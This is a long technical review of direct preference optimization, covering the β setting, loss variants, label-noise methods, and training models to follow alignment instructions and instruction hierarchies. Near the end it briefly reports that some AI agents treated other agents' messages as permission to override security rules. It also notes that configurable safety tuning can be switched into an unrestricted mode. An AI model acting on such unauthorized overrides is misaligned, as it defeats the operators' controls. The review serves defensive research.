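Kruzhilov produced this effect with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback by comparing β = 0.01 with β = 0.02 at half the learning rate, so both settings started with the same product of β and learning rate. After six passes through the data, their validation losses, averaged over four seeds, were nearly equal at 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. The policy with the higher divergence also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.6% compared with 62.4% for the other,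 as judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The losses matched because the gap Δ widened at about the same speed in both settings at first. With the larger β, the loss on each pair then became low sooner and the gap grew more slowly, while with the smaller β the gap kept growing until the product βΔ was the same in both settings. The losses don't always match, however, and on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, two settings matched in the same way had validation losses that differed by up to 0.03.

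The KL divergence and the gap itself are safer measures for comparing runs with different β. Kruzhilov also computes a loss on held-out pairs from the policy's raw gap, with β fixed at 1 regardless of the value used in training. This loss falls as the policy's preference for the better response grows.

On flipped pairs, a held-out loss below 0.693 shows that training has made the model more responsive to the instruction, whatever β is, but the size of the drop again depends on β. For the same policy, the mean loss on the two lock examples is 0.518 at β = 0.1 and 0.673 at β = 0.01, and the second figure could be mistaken for almost no learning.

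### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide the result by β:

loss = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

Subtracting log 2 from the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), makes the loss zero when the gap is zero. Neither this nor dividing the loss by β changes which policy minimises it. The push becomes σ(−βΔ), without the β in front, so it starts at one half for every β. Under the same stopping rule, the final gap is a constant divided by β, with no dead zone and no peak. Lowering β therefore always lets the policy move further, as the KL interpretation predicts.

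Under SGD, the new loss takes the same steps as ordinary DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's. Kruzhilov checked this with eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 and found no statistically significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, so Kruzhilov claims no gain over well-tuned DPO. The benefit is that developers can change β without unknowingly changing the effective learning rate.

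Kruzhilov also presents the new loss as comparable across β, which is only roughly true. While βΔ is small, the loss is close to −Δ/2, so it depends mainly on the gap Δ. At a gap of 50, the loss is −21.9 with β = 0.01 and −19.0 with β = 0.02. These values are proportionally much closer than the ordinary DPO losses for the same two cases, which are 0.47 and 0.31.

As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2. Its gradient with respect to Δ is then constant, so it doesn't shrink however well the policy already separates the responses. Kruzhilov found this version less stable than any run with a positive β and regards it as a limiting case rather than a sensible default.

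### How far AdamW hides the effect

Much of this matters less with AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If β multiplies every gradient by the same amount, it scales both quantities equally and cancels.

The cancellation isn't perfect, because AdamW adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When β is so small that the gradients are similar in size to this constant, the updates shrink. Kruzhilov estimated that the constant halves the first updates when β is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture, on HH-RLHF. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed near the reference model when β was 10⁻⁶ or less, and clearly learnt when β was 0.001.

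Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.2, thousands of times higher than these thresholds, so the dead zone rarely matters in practice with AdamW. Saturation still occurs, because AdamW rescales the combined gradient and can't restore a satisfied pair's share of it. Kruzhilov's evidence is limited to models of up to 4 billion parameters trained with LoRA, and the clearest results come from SGD.

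### Which values work in practice

Tests with more typical values of β mostly fit the interpretation of β as the strength of the KL constraint. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that lowering it, which loosens the constraint, generally improved AlpacaEval 2 results until the constraint became too weak.

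Whether β is too weak can depend on how quality is measured. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) fine-tuned the BLOOMZ model for translation with β between 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, the output tended to repeat itself, and the score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 16.4 to 9.9. At 0.9, it rose to 17.6. But the score on BLEURT, another quality measure, was higher at 0.1 (64.5) than at 0.9 (61.8), and both were above the original model's 60.3.

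A low β can also lengthen answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that average length fell as β rose. KL divergence from the reference model correlated only weakly with length, so it explained only part of this effect.

The best β varies widely between tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose 0.2 for detecting paraphrases, although the differences were modest. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained on pairs that the model itself had ranked, and tried values from 0.1 to 5. The model solved 5.1% of test problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1, and 13.6% in the best configuration, which used β = 5 but still did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the strong constraint helped because the model's rankings were noisy.

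### β is not the sampling temperature

Practitioners often call β the DPO temperature, but *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses both "temperature" and "inverse temperature" for it. β acts as a temperature in the optimal policy, where it divides the reward in exp(r / β), and as an inverse temperature in the loss, where it multiplies the gap Δ in σ(βΔ).

Sampling temperature is a separate setting, used when the trained model generates text. It divides the model's logits before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, regardless of why they were likely. Lowering β during training amplifies only the changes that the reward makes to the reference model's probabilities.

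Lowering β and lowering the sampling temperature can have opposite effects. In the earlier example with two possible responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 refuses with probability 0.40. Halving β raises this to 0.65. Keeping β at 1 and halving the sampling temperature instead lowers it to 0.32, if each response is treated as a single token, because the explanation is still the more likely response at β = 1.

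A developer can imitate a change in β without retraining. Lee and colleagues use an earlier result to approximate the optimal policy for another β by mixing the logits of the trained policy and the reference model. Halving β, for example, means doubling the policy's logits and subtracting the reference model's. In the two-response example this gives exactly 0.65. For longer text the result is approximate because the mixing happens one token at a time. The method also assumes that the trained policy was optimal for its original β.

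### One β for clear and faint instructions

He and colleagues object that using a single β assumes that every pair is equally informative. Alignment instructions make this assumption harder to defend. Annotators might agree 95% of the time about which response better follows "refuse anything risky", but only 60% of the time about which better follows an instruction to sound empathetic. With β = 0.1 for both, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 29 for the first instruction and 4 for the second.

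Whether those are good targets depends on why the second preference is faint. If annotators see little difference in empathy between the responses, a small gap is appropriate. But they might see a large difference and apply the instruction inconsistently. Suppose the reward difference is 1 under both instructions and the KL weight is 0.1. The optimal gap is then 10 for both, which requires a β of 0.29 for the clear instruction and 0.04 for the faint one. A shared β of 0.1 would make the policy follow the clear instruction too strongly and the faint one too weakly. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases, because they depend only on the ratio of reward difference to noise.

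This argument for a smaller β on noisy preferences seems to contradict *Learning from Saturated Data*, where noisy pairs needed a larger one. This is probably because the formula assumes the policy learns the average of many choices. With one label per pair, a flexible policy can also learn the individual mistakes, and a small β lets it widen the gap on a mislabelled pair for longer before the gradient shrinks. A large β limits this, but the policy also learns less from the correct labels.

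Training is also noisier when the labels follow an instruction only weakly. If labels match the policy's predicted probability P on average, the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-ratio margin has variance β²P(1 − P), which is also the loss's curvature. This variance is about five times as large at 60% agreement as at 95%, so an instruction with 60% agreement needs more preference pairs for the noise to average out.

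Giving each instruction its own β would address the difference in noise, but the common part of a flipped pair's two gradients would no longer cancel at the start of training. With β₁ for the strict instruction and β₂ for the permissive one, the combined initial push is:

½(β₁ − β₂) · c + ½(β₁ + β₂) · d

As before, c is the part of the gradient that makes the refusal more likely under both instructions, and d is the part that separates them. With β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.1, the push is 0.1c + 0.2d. If c is more than twice as large as d, which is plausible for two similar prompts, the first updates will mainly teach the model to refuse under either instruction. Methods that set β for each pair carry the same risk unless they give both halves of a flipped pair the same β.

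## Which other settings change how hard each pair is pushed?

Ordinary DPO uses one β for every pair and has no other setting in its loss. Later methods add more, and most of them fit into one formula:

loss = w · [−(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ − δ) − ε · log σ(δ − βΔ)]

This loss is DPO when w = 1, δ = 0 and ε = 0. The weight w and a β that varies between pairs both scale the push on a pair. The offset δ changes how wide the gap must be before the push fades. The smoothing rate ε is the assumed probability that the label is wrong.

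### A β for each batch

The best β seems to depend on how different the two responses are. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF, where the two responses are often close in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's output, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart, a higher β improved the win rate.

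Their method therefore raises β for batches with large reward margins:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

Here M is the batch's average reward margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0.5 and M₀ = 0.5, a batch with an average margin of 1.5 gets a β of 0.15, and one with an average of −0.5 gets 0.05. The method also randomly drops a fifth of each batch, and is more likely to keep pairs with margins near M₀. Wu and colleagues regard pairs with very large margins as uninformative and pairs with very negative margins as possibly mislabelled.

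On HH-RLHF, varying β and applying the filter raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% with DPO to 57.1%. Varying β without the filter gave 55.2%. On two smaller models, varying β alone added at most one point of the total gains of four to six points.

The same formula can set β for each pair, but this worked badly. When 40% of the pairs were easy, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with a β per batch and 16.8% with a β per pair. Individual margins vary more than batch averages, so the β values are more extreme. In the example above, a pair with a margin below −1.5 would get a negative β, so training would push its gap in the wrong direction.

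Setting β per batch happens to help with flipped pairs. If both halves are in the same batch, they have the same β, so the common part of their gradients still cancels at the start of training. However, the filter can drop one half and keep the other.

### A weight from a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, returns to individual pairs but takes the margin from a separate reward model. Let m be that model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by:

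w = σ(c · m) / σ(m)

The coefficient c is above 1 for subtle pairs, where m is near zero, and below 1 for obvious ones. Rho argues that subtle pairs carry the most information, while obvious ones encourage overconfidence. If the labels follow the reward model's probabilities, the best reward margin for a subtle pair is c · m instead of m, as if β were c times smaller. If the reward model strongly favours the rejected response, MADPO sets the weight w to 1, because the formula could otherwise make it enormous.

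The formula does this mainly by giving less weight to labels that conflict with the reward model. With c = 4, a pair with m = 1 has a weight of 1.34, and a pair with m = −1 has a weight of 0.07. The formula reduces the weight of obvious pairs less sharply, since the weight never falls below one half when the reward model agrees with the label.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on sampling temperature. Against the untrained model, DPO led by 42 to 45 points, MADPO with only damping by 48 to 52, and MADPO with only amplification by 80 to 83. So most of the benefit came from the subtle pairs, where the weights also filter out disputed labels. Rho acknowledges that the results cover one model family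 and one task.

### A β from a language model's judgement

SP²DPO, the method of He and colleagues, sets β from the meaning of the responses. Three language models rate how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is justified, both from 0 to 1. Each model does this under three prompts. The basic formula is:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence

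The default version takes the median rating over the prompts, then averages the resulting β over the three models. A serious factual error might get a β near 0.3, and a debatable difference in tone might get a β near 0.03.

He et al. prove that setting a separate β for each pair can't be reduced to weighting that pair's loss. For example, a weight of 3 with β = 0.1 gives the same initial push, 0.15, as a weight of 1 with β = 0.3. At a gap of 10, the push is 0.081 with the first setting and 0.014 with the second.

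β-DPO and SP²DPO thus both give clear pairs a high β, but for opposite reasons. Wu and colleagues want cautious updates on these pairs, and He and colleagues want strong ones. As with a fixed β, each view fits a different stage of training.

### A finite target for the gap

When preferences are nearly certain, DPO can fit them so closely that the KL penalty has little effect. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), this concern led Azar and colleagues to introduce identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that DPO loses the regularisation that RLHF gets from its separate reward model.

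IPO changes the reward. In the version that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents, a response's reward is its probability of beating a response drawn from the reference model. This can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has no limit. Suppose the reference model produces only two responses, equally often, and everyone prefers the first. Counting a response against itself as half a win, the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The optimal gap is the reward difference divided by the KL weight β, or 1/(2β). IPO uses this as the target for every pair:

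loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, and training shrinks any larger gap. If annotators choose the preferred response 99% of the time, IPO's average loss is lowest at a gap of 4.9, and DPO's at 46. For the two lock examples with corrected gaps of 6 and 2, IPO would narrow the first gap and widen the second until both reached 5.

IPO's finite target can be too small to correct the policy's ranking of a pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target for the raw gap is the reference gap plus 1/(2β), and that this sum must be positive for the policy to rank the pair correctly. The permissive lock pair has a reference gap of −3, so its target is +2. With a reference gap of −47, the policy would still favour the refusal at zero loss unless β was below about 0.011. IPO also controls only the difference between the two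 likelihoods, so both can still fall.

Published versions of the loss differ in scale. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as (βΔ − ½)², which has the same target but a gradient 100 times smaller at β = 0.1. A learning rate that works for one version may therefore fail with the other, especially under SGD.

The same survey describes a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. Evidence from language models is mixed. IPO did well in Wu and colleagues' dialogue tests, but in Rho's summarisation test MADPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 points, about twice the margin by which it beat DPO.

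### A wider gap for a stronger preference

DPO with an offset requires a larger gap when the preferred response is much better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use this loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ), with δ = α · f(score(y+) − score(y−))

The offset δ is an increasing function f of the difference between the two responses' scores, multiplied by a strength setting α. The scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. The offset therefore varies between pairs, whereas SimPO's target margin is the same for every pair. With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, a gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.73 under DPO, so training keeps widening the gap for longer. Unlike IPO's target, the offset doesn't stop the gap from growing further.

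Amini and colleagues compared the methods by reward and KL divergence and looked for runs that no other run beat on both measures. When they trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, 66% to 100% of these best runs used the offset, depending on the amount of data. When the task was avoiding toxic text, the range was 57% to 100%. This comparison is less sensitive to the choice of β than a single win rate, because changing β mostly trades reward against divergence.

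The offset widens the gap on clear preferences, while MADPO restrains it. Which is better probably depends on why the preference is clear. A wide gap guards against a serious failure if the rejected response is toxic, but achieves little if the response is merely clumsy and the model would rarely write it anyway.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to the DPO loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes the smoothed loss as a weighted sum of the loss for the recorded label, with weight 1 − ε, and the loss for the opposite label, with weight ε. Label smoothing also creates a finite target for the gap. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 22, where the predicted probability is 0.9.

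Robust DPO, from the same paper, adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the saturation factor in DPO's push, σ(−βΔ), whereas conservative DPO subtracts ε from it to limit confidence in any one label. The added term compensates for wrong labels, which push the opposite way, so that the average push over noisy data matches the push from clean data.

Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate ε for each pair. (They use "flipping" for labelling errors, not for deliberate reversals under a new instruction.) Their method, FA-DPO, predicts ε from the responses' lengths, likelihoods and reward margins, and uses the loss:

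loss = −log[(1 − ε) · P + ε · (1 − P)], with P = σ(βΔ)

The push is zero when ε = 0.5 and reverses when ε is higher, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the labels in UltraFeedback. With 40% reversed, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for conservative DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its starting model was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse using features like those FA-DPO uses to detect errors, so the errors were unusually predictable. With the original labels, Pythia's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO.

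### When an instruction looks like noise

Without the instruction, the opposite labels in a flipped pair look like an annotation error, so a method designed to suppress errors may also suppress the signal that teaches the model to switch. This is an inference from the formulas, since the experiments above didn't use flipped pairs.

Suppose early training has made the policy favour the refusal under both instructions, with a reward margin of 2 on the strict example and −2 on the permissive one. DPO's push, before multiplying by β, is 0.12 on the strict example and 0.88 on the permissive one, so the permissive example strongly counteracts the drift toward refusal. FA-DPO with ε = 0.3 for both examples reduces these pushes to 0.06 and 0.12, so the net correction falls from 0.76 to 0.06.

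The estimate of ε could then get worse. Both halves of a flipped pair have the same length features, so an estimate based on length gives them the same ε. If the policy also ranks the responses the same way under both instructions, ε = 0.5 best fits the two opposite labels, and that value removes the push.

Other methods have related problems. If MADPO's reward model doesn't receive the instruction and favours the refusal by 1, the weights with c = 4 are 1.34 for the strict example and 0.07 for the permissive one. Wu and colleagues also tested filters based on gradient size. The best one dropped the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which they suspected had reversed labels. On flipped pairs, that filter would tend to drop the half that the policy has learnt less well.

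Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, remove the influence of context, such as whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, because they treat it as a source of bias. Their algorithm adds several contexts to the prompt in turn and trains on the same label in each. If the contexts were the strict and permissive instructions, each example in a flipped pair would be trained under both. The two examples would then cancel completely at the start of training, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

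Including the instruction in whatever estimates the noise or the margin, and measuring annotator disagreement separately under each instruction, addresses this problem. Using the same small ε for all pairs is also fairly safe, because it weakens both halves of a flipped pair equally at the start of training.

### Setting values for each instruction

Developers could set any of these values separately for each alignment instruction. For example, ε could depend on how consistently annotators apply an instruction, and δ on how strongly they prefer one response under it. The experiments described here set the values per dataset, batch or pair, not per instruction. He and colleagues come closest by proposing, as future work, a higher maximum β for safety than for style, but these categories describe how two responses differ, not which instruction the model received.

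As with β, different values of ε or δ for the two halves of a flipped pair would leave some of the common gradient uncancelled. The table compares the initial push towards refusal under both instructions with the push that separates the instructions, using the earlier c and d for the two parts of the gradient:

| Setting that varies | Strict | Permissive | Multiplier of c ÷ multiplier of d |
|---|---|---|---|
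| β | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Smoothing rate ε | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Offset δ | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |

The offset is the mildest of these settings, and its ratio can't exceed one third as long as both offsets are zero or positive. A different β for each instruction could also work with Kruzhilov's centred-softplus loss, because its initial push doesn't depend on β. The common parts would cancel at the start, and β would affect only how soon each push faded. This combination still needs testing.

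### Gains compared with ordinary tuning

Choosing β and the learning rate well can matter more than any of these additions. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov's two settings of β and learning rate produced win rates 13.8 points apart. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, β = 0.1 beat β = 0.5 by 9 points. Varying β by batch, without the filter, added only 0.7 points.

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison, choosing DPO's β from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

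| Model | DPO, tuned β | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version | Random β per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 | 6.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 | 39.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | not reported | 31.23 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 | 32.02 |

The default version of SP²DPO did slightly worse than tuned DPO on all three models where He and colleagues ran it. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of four models, but they picked it using the same scores they report, and from more candidates than they tried for DPO. SP²DPO's advantage is avoiding a separate search over β for each model. It also beat random β values, so the ratings contain some useful information, although the average β may have differed too.

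β-DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. With training settings from the SimPO paper, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 21.0% to 23.6% on Mistral-7B, though Mistral's raw win rate fell by about a point.

MADPO's lead over DPO is much larger. Rho tuned β for every method but tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the paper lists a single learning rate. MADPO's amplification acts like a lower β on subtle pairs, so a wider search might narrow the lead.

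These benchmarks don't test switching between alignment instructions. A comparison that tested it would need held-out flipped pairs, with β and the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

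## What happens with instructions that are new to the model or unsafe to follow?

If a developer has trained a model on "Refuse any potentially harmful request", an operator might later paraphrase it as "Turn down anything that could do harm". "Refuse any request about weapons" would be a new instruction of a familiar kind, because it also sets a refusal boundary. "Refuse any potentially harmful request, and use at most 50 words" would combine two instructions that might have appeared only separately in training.

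Paraphrases of training instructions should be the easiest new instructions to follow, but many tests don't include them. The evaluations of configurable safety tuning and configurable preference tuning reused system prompts from training. Wanaskar and colleagues merged synonyms when they built a benchmark for their method, so each of its ten instruction types has one fixed template.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) comes closer, because it sets system and user instructions in conflict and varies which is worded more forcefully. On a language-detection task, a small Qwen model trained with DPO scored 0.84 even when the user's instruction had the stronger wording, while the untrained model's performance collapsed. On translation, however, the best score for any version of that model was 0.44.

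Researchers could use held-out flipped pairs to test directly whether the effect of training carries over to paraphrased instructions. In the lock example, the two corrected gaps added up to 8, which is how much training had increased the model's response to the instruction. If the sum stayed near 8 with reworded instructions, the model would have learnt something about their meaning. If it fell to zero, training would have had no effect beyond that of prompting the original model with those wordings.

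### Janus and its 197,000 system messages

Researchers have tested new instructions more than paraphrases. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Janus on unusually varied system messages. They suspected that open models handled unfamiliar messages badly because they had been trained on generic ones such as "You are a helpful assistant".

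The researchers began with 65,653 user requests from existing datasets. They described what a reader might want along four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo used 107 handwritten examples to generate three new sets of preferences for each request, turned each set into a system message, and wrote a response to fit it. For a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python, one system message calls for a mentor who assumes basic programming knowledge, shows several solutions and respects coding ethics.

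The resulting dataset had about 197,000 system messages, each with its own response. For preference training, the researchers picked one system message per request. They used the response written for that message as the preferred response, and a response written for one of the request's other two messages as the rejected one.

Janus's pairs therefore resemble one half of a flipped pair. If the choice of message was arbitrary, a policy that ignored the message would have no general way to predict the winner, and its expected loss on new pairs would be at least log 2. But each training pair has only one label, so the policy could memorise the winners. Using every ordered pairing of the three responses would have produced six examples per request, about 394,000 in total, including the reversals. Janus's method also assumes that a response written for another message is worse under this one,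 whereas BPS checks each reversal.

The team trained Mistral 7B in several ways. One version used supervised fine-tuning on all the responses. Another used a third of them, followed by DPO on the preference pairs. A further version used ORPO, which combines a supervised loss with a comparison of the two responses' odds and needs no reference model. The test had 921 new system messages attached to requests from five benchmarks, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5:

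| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus, supervised on one third of the data | 4.14 |
| Janus, supervised on all the data | 4.17 |
| Janus with ORPO | 4.18 |
| Janus, one third of the data, then DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |

DPO added 0.10 to the model it started from, while tripling the supervised data added only 0.03. Human judges rated the supervised Janus at least as good as Mistral 7B Instruct in 75.2% of comparisons and at least as good as GPT-4 in 66.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.9% for the GPT-4 comparison and names a different version of the model.)

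These scores are weaker evidence of instruction-following than they appear. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training responses, test messages and scoring guides, and also judged the results, so Janus may have scored well partly by imitating GPT-4 Turbo. Human annotators also found that 23.7% of the reference answers followed the user's request but not the system message, but the researchers removed only 24 of the original 945 test cases.

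Janus's score fell only slightly when it was tested without system messages, even though the scoring guides still reflected the missing messages. Lee, Park and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also suggests that a generally good answer earns most of the marks, as it did on Preference Bench, where the better response was usually clear without the context. Janus's three answers to the same request shared less wording than those of Mistral 7B Instruct or GPT-4 Turbo. This is some more direct evidence that Janus adapts, but it doesn't show that each answer fits its message.

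A reward model trained on the same pairs could give high rewards to responses that merely paraphrased the system message. Lee, Park and colleagues found that further training on general helpfulness data prevented this. Any method that scores a response against an instruction may face the same problem.

### New kinds and new combinations

Janus's test messages share little wording with its training messages, and each combines values from four dimensions. A good score could therefore come from understanding new values or from recombining familiar ones. To test recombination alone, developers would train the model on each instruction separately, leave pairs of instructions out of training, and check whether a single answer satisfies both instructions in a pair.

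Some tasks in OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* dataset (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) combine two to six simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" and writing valid JSON. Because the training included combinations, success on them doesn't establish that a model can combine rules it has only seen separately.

The evidence on new safety rules is more encouraging. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that receives a written safety configuration along with the conversation. They report that it generalises better to configurations absent from training, with F1 scores of 94.6% on one benchmark and 75.8% on another. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms. Language models trained with this reward model also balanced helpfulness and safety better than the baselines. However, the F1 scores measure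 how well a model judges responses under a new rule, which may be easier than writing a response that obeys it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on rules that a program can check, then tested its responses with written safety policies in the system prompt. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training tasks had mostly concerned subjects such as passwords, banned words and output formats. The change in subject matter between training and testing was larger than in Janus's test.

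### Training compared with prompting alone

A new instruction can also be put in the prompt of a model without this training, so the training is worthwhile only if it works better than that. Lee, Park and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison with Janus, using supervised fine-tuning. All four models below trained on the same user requests and received the new system messages in the test. MT-Bench is a separate test of general helpfulness, scored out of 10.

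| System messages in training | Responses in training | Score with new messages | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for varied messages | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Written for varied messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The first two models rely on prompting alone to handle a specific message. Training on varied messages and responses raised the score by about 0.3. Nearly half of that gain came from training on the varied responses without the messages, and including the messages added the other 0.16.

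Guo and colleagues compared their trained model with the original GPT-5-Mini, giving both the same safety policy in the prompt. The trained model was safer in every category they tested, so prompting alone didn't match training in this comparison. However, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, not DPO.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, June 2026) seems at first to favour prompting over DPO. In the study, language models inferred written principles from 20 preference pairs and combined them into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words. A judge model then compared answers from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct with this prompt against answers from the same model after DPO on about 1,000 pairs. The judge preferred the prompted answers on all seven datasets, with an average win rate of 75%.

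The DPO model never received the written principles, in training or in the test, so this comparison doesn't directly test instruction-conditioned training. Each dataset also had one fixed standard, so neither model had to switch between standards. A direct comparison would give the same specification in the prompt to an untrained model and a model trained with specifications, then change the specification.

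The 75% figure also needs some caution, because Krishnan and colleagues chose the best principle-writing model separately for each dataset, using the results they report. With the same model for every dataset, the average was 69% to 71%. They also tried only one DPO recipe. Against the untrained model, the two methods did about equally well, at 70% for the written prompt and 71% for DPO. On general helpfulness data, where preferences were too varied to fit into a few rules, the written prompt won only 55% of comparisons with the untrained model, while DPO won 70%.

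### Instructions from the wrong person

A model trained to follow written instructions about what to refuse may also obey instructions from someone who has no right to set them. Gallego's configurable safety tuning trains an unrestricted mode that a system prompt can turn on. Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge that flexible system messages may make a model easier to misuse. They included a harmlessness value in every system message used for training, but anyone who writes a system message after training can leave it out.

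Flipped pairs don't teach a model whether to follow the system prompt or the user when their instructions conflict. In the lock examples, the instruction is always in the system prompt and the user request contains only a question. None of them pairs a system prompt containing "Refuse any potentially harmful request" with a user request that adds "Only refuse clearly dangerous requests". To learn to handle this conflict, the model needs examples with the strict instruction in I, the permissive sentence inside x, and the refusal as the preferred response.

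Models without this kind of preference training have the same problem. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) cites the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

### Ranking instructions by source

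The most developed approach is an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, then tool. The model provider writes the system message, the developer of an application writes the developer message, and tool messages contain material such as search results. Under this scheme, an operator's alignment instruction would normally go in the developer message. OpenAI also trained its open gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages, and both above user messages, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

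Guo and colleagues state the rule as a procedure. Let B be the set of acceptable responses, which at first includes every response. For each role, from the highest to the lowest, let C be the set that its instructions allow:

if B and C overlap, replace B with B ∩ C; otherwise leave B unchanged

Suppose the system message allows only refusals to the lock-picking request. If the user asks the model to explain anyway, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should still refuse. If the user asks for one sentence, the model should give a one-sentence refusal, which satisfies both. Each step can shrink B but never enlarge it, so a developer's permissive instruction works only if the provider's message allows both refusing and explaining.

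Preference pairs can teach a model to rank system messages above user messages. Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 pairs from simple text-processing commands. In one pair, the system message is a command to put the user message inside XML tags, and the user message is a command to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred response tags the user message, and the rejected one swaps the case of the system message. Exchanging the two commands makes case-swapping the preferred operation, much as changing the instruction reverses the preference in a flipped pair.

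Chen and colleagues trained two open models on these pairs with DPO at β = 0.1, then tested them on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. They divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance on the same task without conflict. The average ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. On tasks without conflicts, the average score rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma.

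Adding the new pairs to 6,306 pairs from an existing dataset gave gains of 18.0 and 10.5 points over training on the existing pairs alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of that gain may have come from the extra data. Because the system message comes before the user message in the training examples, a model could also learn to obey whichever instruction comes first rather than to obey the system message, and it would be impossible to tell from the pairs alone which it had learned.

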